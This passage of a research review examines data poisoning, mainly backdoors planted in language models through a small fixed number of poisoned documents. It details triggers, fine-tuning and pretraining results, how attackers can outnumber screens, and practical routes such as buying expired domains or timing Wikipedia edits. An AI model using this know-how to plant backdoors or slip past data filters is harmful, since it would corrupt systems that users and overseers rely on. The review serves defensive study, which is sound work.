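| All three language models, three examples per activity | only poisoned samples tested | 100% | not measured | not measured |
| FLIFRA, 5% quota | not reported | over 95% | under 3% | not reported for this setting |
| FLIFRA, 10% of devices compromised | not reported | not reported | not reported | F1 of 96.4–98.1% |
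| FLIFRA, 40% of devices compromised | not reported | not reported | not reported | F1 of 92.9–94.9% |

The FLIFRA results with 10% and 40% of devices compromised cover three collections of network traffic. Plain averaging of the updates did worse than FLIFRA, with an F1 of 92.0 to 94.0% at 10% and 82.7 to 85.7% at 40%. The server check without the screen on each device scored between the two. Adding that screen improved F1 by about 1 point at 10% and by 2.6 to 3.5 points at 40%, so it helped more when there was more poison to remove.

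FLIFRA still lost 3 to 4 points as the share of compromised devices rose. A distorted median update could explain this loss, since compromised devices help determine the median. WeiDetect, which checks updates against trusted data, lost less than 1 point over the same range. It started from a lower F1, but on UNSW-NB15 with 40% of devices compromised, it scored 93.3% compared with FLIFRA's 92.9%.

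## Language-model experiments on the number of poisoned documents

Large language models learn from far more data than IoT detectors do, and much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In 2025, the largest experiment of its kind found that a larger training set did not protect models against one simple backdoor. Size would protect them if the poisoning rate decided the outcome, because even 0.1% of a large training set is more text than most attackers could plant.

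### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each of these eight training sets and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

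The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a chosen trigger phrase. The gibberish does little harm in itself, but researchers can measure it during training. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

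With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of even the smallest model's standard training set.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Clean tokens per poisoned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 28,600 |
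| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 619,000 |

The models in the table grow along with their training sets, so the table alone doesn't prove that the amount of clean data is irrelevant. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the extra dilution of the poison. The versions trained on half and twice as much text partly separate the two effects, because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack worked about equally well in all of them.

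A second experiment covered a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5%. The team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned examples at every rate. Packing many poisoned examples into one training batch made each of them less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many examples in a single update.

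### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the shorter training that turns a general model into, for example, a helpful assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo and the language-switching backdoor. Success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. With 90 poisoned examples, sets of those sizes have about 10 and about 1,100 clean examples per poisoned one.

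The number isn't quite constant. The team fitted this formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, where *n* is the size of the set and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

According to the fitted formula, reaching a success rate of 80% takes about 17% more poison in a set of 100,000 examples than in a set of 1,000. Other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is no basis for predictions about much larger sets. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, had a much larger effect. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

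### Does this contradict the claim about ratios?

Dunn and colleagues concluded from their IoT experiment that a detector needs far more normal observations than poisoned ones. In the pretraining experiment, the backdoor worked even though clean tokens outnumbered poisoned ones by at least 7,000 to 1, so a high ratio isn't enough to prevent a backdoor. But a high ratio may be necessary for good general performance, which is what the IoT study measured. The poisoned language models wrote normal text when the trigger was absent, so an accuracy test like the one in the IoT study would not have revealed the backdoor.

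The worst-case theory described earlier allows for both results, because it counts errors over ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger.

The number of poisoned documents needed may stay nearly constant because the ratio that matters is that of poisoned to clean documents among those containing the trigger. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it supplies almost no counterexamples. The documents with the trigger include 250 poisoned ones and practically no clean ones, whether the whole training set has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The port-23 attack on intrusion detectors works in a similar way, since its success depends on how many clean port-23 records contradict the flipped ones.

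The 2025 experiment did not test this interpretation. For every poisoned example in the Llama experiment, the team added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so only the amount of unrelated, harmless data varied independently. The interpretation also doesn't explain why the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, when the local ratio was as favourable to the attacker as with 250. A model apparently needs some minimum exposure to learn the association.

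*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a different explanation based on a simplified mathematical model, in which an attacker with less poison can compensate with a stronger trigger. The strength required grows as one over the square root of the poisoning rate if the network's internal features stay fixed during training, but only as one over the fourth root if the network learns new features. Between the smallest and largest models in the table above, the poisoning rate fell by a factor of 22, which would require a trigger 4.7 times stronger with fixed features and 2.2 times stronger with learned ones. The theory makes a weak dependence on the rate plausible, but it doesn't predict a constant number of documents.

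### When clean data contradicts the poison

If the local-ratio explanation is right, the proportion of poison should matter whenever ordinary clean examples contradict the poison. They do contradict poison without a trigger, because it is meant to change how the model answers everyone.

The 2026 study *Phantom Transfer* ran such a test, using ordinary-looking answers that give the model a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, in this case Catholicism. It found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Poisoned examples made up 40% of both sets. The study notes the contrast with the 2025 result. The local-ratio explanation accounts for the difference, because the clean examples answer the same general kind of question without the hidden fondness.

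Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested false facts. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models only on true and false statements about the same facts, such as whether Paris or Marseille is the capital of France. They then checked which answer each model gave a higher probability.

| False share of the statements | True statements per false one | Facts for which the model preferred the false answer |
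|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5–9% |
| 50% | 1 | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | 0.1 or none | over 55% |

This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio. The amount of training stayed the same, so a set with five times the share of false statements also had five times as many of them. Adding true statements to a fixed number of false ones would separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the number.

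### When similar clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data that resembles the poison but lacks the trigger can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

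The added data had to resemble the poison. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions made the German answers disappear. An image classifier behaved similarly. The poison was 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. After training on these and some correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier classified 9.8% of patched images of those last four digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised that to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%.

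Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. For *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the model gives the strength of the backdoor as

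*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *qn*꜀)).

Here *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on exactly the same task. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Backdoor strength *L* |
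|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, same task | 76% |
| 100 | 100,000, same task | 6% |

With plenty of similar clean data, the last term almost vanishes and *L* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. A web-sized training set contains plenty of normal text for comparison, so the same formula might help explain the near-constant number of poisoned documents in pretraining. This is speculative, because the team designed the formula for fine-tuning.

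Removing the names from every prompt came closest to testing the local ratio directly. The clean and poisoned lists then looked alike, so the clean ones could contradict the poison. German answers fell to zero, even in mixtures where they had exceeded 90% with the names included. However, poisoned lists without names also failed when there was no clean data, so contradiction can't fully explain the drop. A more decisive test would add clean documents that contain the trigger and continue normally.

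Clarke and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues on similar hidden traits without a trigger. When 25% of the data came from an unbiased model, the effect nearly disappeared, although poisoned examples still outnumbered clean ones 3 to 1. So the same kind of clean data can weaken a trait when there is no trigger and strengthen it when there is one.

With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. When training batches averaged less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. The gibberish attack worked at much lower poisoning rates, so the point at which dilution starts to help probably depends on the behaviour and the training method. Apart from the image classifier, all the evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models.

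### Clean training after the poison

Clean data may help more when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in. When Souly and colleagues put all the harmful requests at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 harmless examples, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Mixing a similar amount of harmless data with the poison had made little difference. With mixed data, the model trains on new poison until the end, which may reinforce what it would otherwise forget.

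Further clean pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had distributed the poison. Training on examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Fine-tuning a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. These examples didn't need to contain the trigger, because they taught the model not to answer in German whether or not the trigger was present. A defender has to guess what the backdoor does before preparing such examples.

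Later clean training doesn't always remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the pretraining data of models that they then trained to operate a computer through text commands. When the trigger was present, the finished agent could run a command chosen by the attacker. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts in the largest model after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the third. The team counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, and only about half of the individual attempts did. None of the clean stages targeted the backdoor, so they may have taught the model new skills without weakening the link between the trigger and the command.

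### Other kinds of harm

These later studies extend the 2025 work to new behaviours but do not repeat the gibberish experiment, and the figure of 250 documents does not hold in all of them. In the agent study, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes, 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 92.7% result came at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. However, the agent study's documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much poisoned text, and the two studies' document counts are not directly comparable.

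The agent study can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. With the less effective trigger, Hu and colleagues tested 50,000 poisoned documents in training sets of different sizes.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
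| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The success rate follows neither the number of poisoned documents, which is constant, nor the poisoning rate, which falls steadily. Each row is a single training run, and success varied widely between identical runs at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, from 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model. At that poisoning rate, success rose with model size on average, which is worrying because commercial models are much larger.

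Training on more documents that state a false fact makes a model more likely to believe it, up to a point. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested 40 false facts on Qwen3-8B and found that the model's rate of belief was 8% after training on one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents and 32% with 500. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used 1,000 false statements per fact, and eight models then preferred the wrong capital city in 96 to 100% of direct questions. The effect on decisions was much smaller. In a guessing game based on the models' yes-or-no answers about capitals, the false city won only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The measured strength of an attack can therefore depend heavily on the test, whatever the ratio of clean to poisoned data.

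Several other studies report only a poisoning rate. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that attack success against a reasoning model rose from 0% to over 80% at a rate of 2%. *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, mentions attacks that made medical answers worse by poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr in which a backdoor that unlocks all harmful requests failed when less than about 5% of the human preference data was poisoned. In a data set of fixed size, a higher rate also means more poisoned examples, so either the rate or the number could explain these results.

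### What screening can do about a fixed number

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, removing them is a good defence, while diluting them with unrelated clean data does little to help. A screen that catches more than 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves fewer than 100, which was too few for the gibberish attack. A lower catch rate may also be enough, because nobody tested any number between 100 and 250.

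The screen's false removal rate also matters less for the number of poisoned documents than for the ratio. Wrongly removing clean documents loses training data but doesn't change the number of poisoned ones, so a defender with text to spare can use a very strict screen. Even discarding 60% of the documents at random helps, because it cuts 250 poisoned documents to about 100, though it leaves the clean-to-poisoned ratio unchanged. As the base-rate calculation for screens implies, nearly everything a strict screen removes from such a large set will be clean.

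An attacker who expects a screen can submit more poisoned documents. If the screen catches a share *t* of them, the attacker must submit 250/(1 − *t*) on average to get 250 through.

| Catch rate | Documents needed for 250 to get through | Share of the 13-billion model's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 625 | 0.0004% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.0016% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.016% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.16% |

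Each extra nine in the catch rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means the attacker must plant ten times as many documents. That is an obstacle for someone with a handful of websites, but not necessarily for a well-resourced attacker. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that vandalising Wikipedia at the right moments could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set, which is more than the last row of the table requires. But 250,000 documents with the same trigger should be much easier to notice than 250, and finding one could expose them all. The table assumes that the catch rate stays the same as the number of documents grows.

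A number of leftover poisoned documents that is safe for one attack may be unsafe for another. The language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo took only 50 to 90 examples, and fewer at a high learning rate. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't treat 100 as a safe limit, and Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. This may be impossible for some kinds of poison, since *Phantom Transfer* found that the effect of its poison survived both filtering and paraphrasing of the fine-tuning data.

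## What is known from deployed systems and practitioners

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose how much poison to add, but outside the laboratory the amount depends on how much of the data an attacker can reach. The evidence about deployed systems consists mainly of measurements of opportunities to poison data, a few reported attempts and surveys of practitioners. None of it measures how much of a deployed model's training data is poisoned, or what share of the poison a screen catches in everyday use.

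### Buying part of a data set

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainers don't distribute the images because of cost, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from the original sites. If a site's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured what share of the images in these collections was on domains that were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60.

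The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. The shares are minimums, and each image count is the share multiplied by the size of the collection.

| Collection (release year) | Images listed | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
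| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |

Older collections tend to have more expired domains, so an attacker can buy control of a larger share of their images. But newer collections are so much bigger that the same money buys control of far more images. FaceScrub looks the most exposed by poisoning rate but the least by number of poisoned images.

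To test whether people still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains. By this rule, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The team served error messages instead of images, so it did not poison any data.

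The paper reports a test of the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, in which the attacker could replace images but not captions and had $1,000 to spend on domains. With 1,000 replaced images, the trained model misclassified the chosen target image in 60% of cases, although there were about 408,000 clean images for each poisoned one. As in the language-model experiments, a very high ratio of clean to poisoned data did not prevent the attack.

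Carlini and colleagues also searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, to see whether anybody had already done this. In CC-3M they found one, whose new owner was a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed within a year or so, but a check of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, found nothing malicious. These results are fairly good evidence that nobody had used this method on a large scale against those two collections, but they don't show whether anybody had used other methods.

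### What the maintainers changed

After the warning, six collections began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Download software can then discard any image that no longer matches its hash. This catches every image that somebody swaps after the maintainer computed the hash, whatever the ratio of clean to poisoned data, because the check compares each file only with its own earlier version. It can't catch poison that was there from the start, and attackers can have a chance to add it before a collection is even released. Because collecting COYO-700M took almost a year, 0.1% of its images were already for sale for $1,000 on the day it was released.

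The check also discards much clean data. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, 1.8 million no longer matched the originals. If nearly all of those changes were harmless, such as resizing, the check wrongly removes about 62% of the images. A looser comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design poisoned images to pass it.

Users also have to run the hash check. Carlini and colleagues added it as an option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Three collections that appeared after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

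Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. Developers train models on copies of all its articles, which it publishes twice a month. The articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before an article is copied, and the edit only has to survive briefly. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get poison into 6.5% of English articles, and into between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. English Wikipedia supplies about 1.5% of the Pile, a training set for language models, so poisoning 6.5% of it would poison at most 0.1% of that set. Holding each copy back for a day would help, since about half of the edits that editors eventually reverse are undone within five minutes, and about 90% within a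 day.

### Reported attempts

The clearest account of real poisoning concerns Gmail, whose spam filter learns partly from users' reports. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", which is label flipping in one direction. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't give the share of reports that were false, which would be the poisoning rate, or say whether the filter got worse.

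He recommends three safeguards:

- Limit how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute.
- Run the newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their answers.
- Require the new filter to classify a curated "golden" set of messages correctly before launch.

Limiting how much each user can contribute directly affects the ratio of clean to poisoned data. If a filter learns from a million reports and accepts at most ten per account, an attacker who wants to supply 5% of them needs 5,000 accounts. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, gives similar advice. Criminals trade in stolen and fake accounts, as Bursztein notes, so a limit makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. The golden set is a trusted test set like the one in RONI, and it also fails to detect backdoors.

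The evidence is weaker for language models. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Later research found popular chatbots citing the network's sites, but this doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it never trained on.

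### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they knew of anyone circumventing their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but many of their descriptions were vague or concerned other problems, such as data breaches. Two people, 1.4% of the sample, described poisoning. One wrote only that systems had been "retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

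The sample wasn't random. Even if it had been, two cases in 139 would be compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 5%.

A third participant described a problem that could easily have been mistaken for poisoning. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model did worse than its predecessor. The participant blamed a badly configured filter.

When participants who considered poisoning irrelevant explained why in their own words, fourteen said outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would bother. Five relied on people who check or curate the data, and another five on some other defence. So some companies check their data, but the answers don't show how much poison the checks would catch.

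*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a second survey, asked 271 practitioners who could access their data and where it came from. About 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said it was open to the public. But among participants whose final training set was closed, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources.

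The survey compared these answers with the amounts of data that attackers alter in research papers.

| Share of the training data | Poisoning papers that alter this much | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Practitioners who get this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

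The last two figures are upper limits, because the questionnaire used different ranges, and about a fifth of participants didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many papers assume attackers have unrealistically wide access.

The mismatch is probably larger than the table suggests, at least for data from the web. The share of public data is the most that outsiders could alter, and a single attacker would rarely control all of it. If a company takes half its data from the web and an attacker controls 0.05% of that half (the share of LAION-400M that $1,000 would buy), the poisoning rate is 0.025%, or about 4,000 clean examples per poisoned one. The flip rates of 5 to 30% in the IoT experiments are hundreds of times higher.

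High poisoning rates are more plausible when the attacker is an insider. A labeller who handles a tenth of the records and flips every label poisons 10% of the set. Compromised devices that supply their own training data could have a similar effect. An IoT operator may therefore face much higher rates than a company that collects web pages.

Screening its own data doesn't fully protect a company, because poison could also arrive inside a model from a third party. In Grosse and colleagues' study, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned third-party models. The researchers say they don't know what quality checks companies apply to public data. They asked how easy it was to assess training data quality, but the answers were too uninformative to use.

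### No confirmed case in IoT data

The surveys and accounts above record no confirmed poisoning of the training data for an IoT system or an intrusion detector. Such attacks are therefore probably not both common and obvious, but rare or well-hidden ones could easily have gone unreported.

One reason is that successful poisoning is hard to notice, because a detector that has learned to treat an attacker's traffic as normal raises no alarm. Another is that companies have little incentive to publish their failures. For *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) could assemble only 32 AI security incidents of any kind, and they found that published reports leave out crucial information about the company and the application.

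The surveys are also too small to be conclusive. Only 15 participants in the 2022 survey worked in IT security. Even if none of them had ever encountered poisoning, as many as 18% of similar practitioners could have, at the 95% confidence level.

### What official texts ask for

*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review data security guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and other agencies. Much of the guidance concerns where data comes from. It advises maintainers of web collections to publish hashes and check periodically whether the data has changed, and users to ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. For web pages that nobody has curated, it suggests trusting an image and its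 caption only if the pair appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. It advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid such data for now.

The NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection and filtering in their guidance but set no standard for either. They consider it impractical at present to prescribe precise filtering methods for the largest models and call the task a "best-effort endeavor". They write that developers should ideally provide test results showing that their filters work, but they don't specify a test or a minimum catch rate. They also advise outnumbering the poison with clean data, but they don't give a ratio or say how few poisoned examples count as "small in number".

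NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences and doesn't set requirements, and its statements about quantity are equally general.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it is no more specific. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour (European Commission, *Article 15*). Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Grosse and colleagues consider that qualification crucial, because not every attack is possible against every system. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Act gives little indication of what is appropriate. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so a detector for household cameras may fall outside it.

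These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply are late. Those standards could define a test for screening, but until they appear, each company has to decide how much screening is enough.
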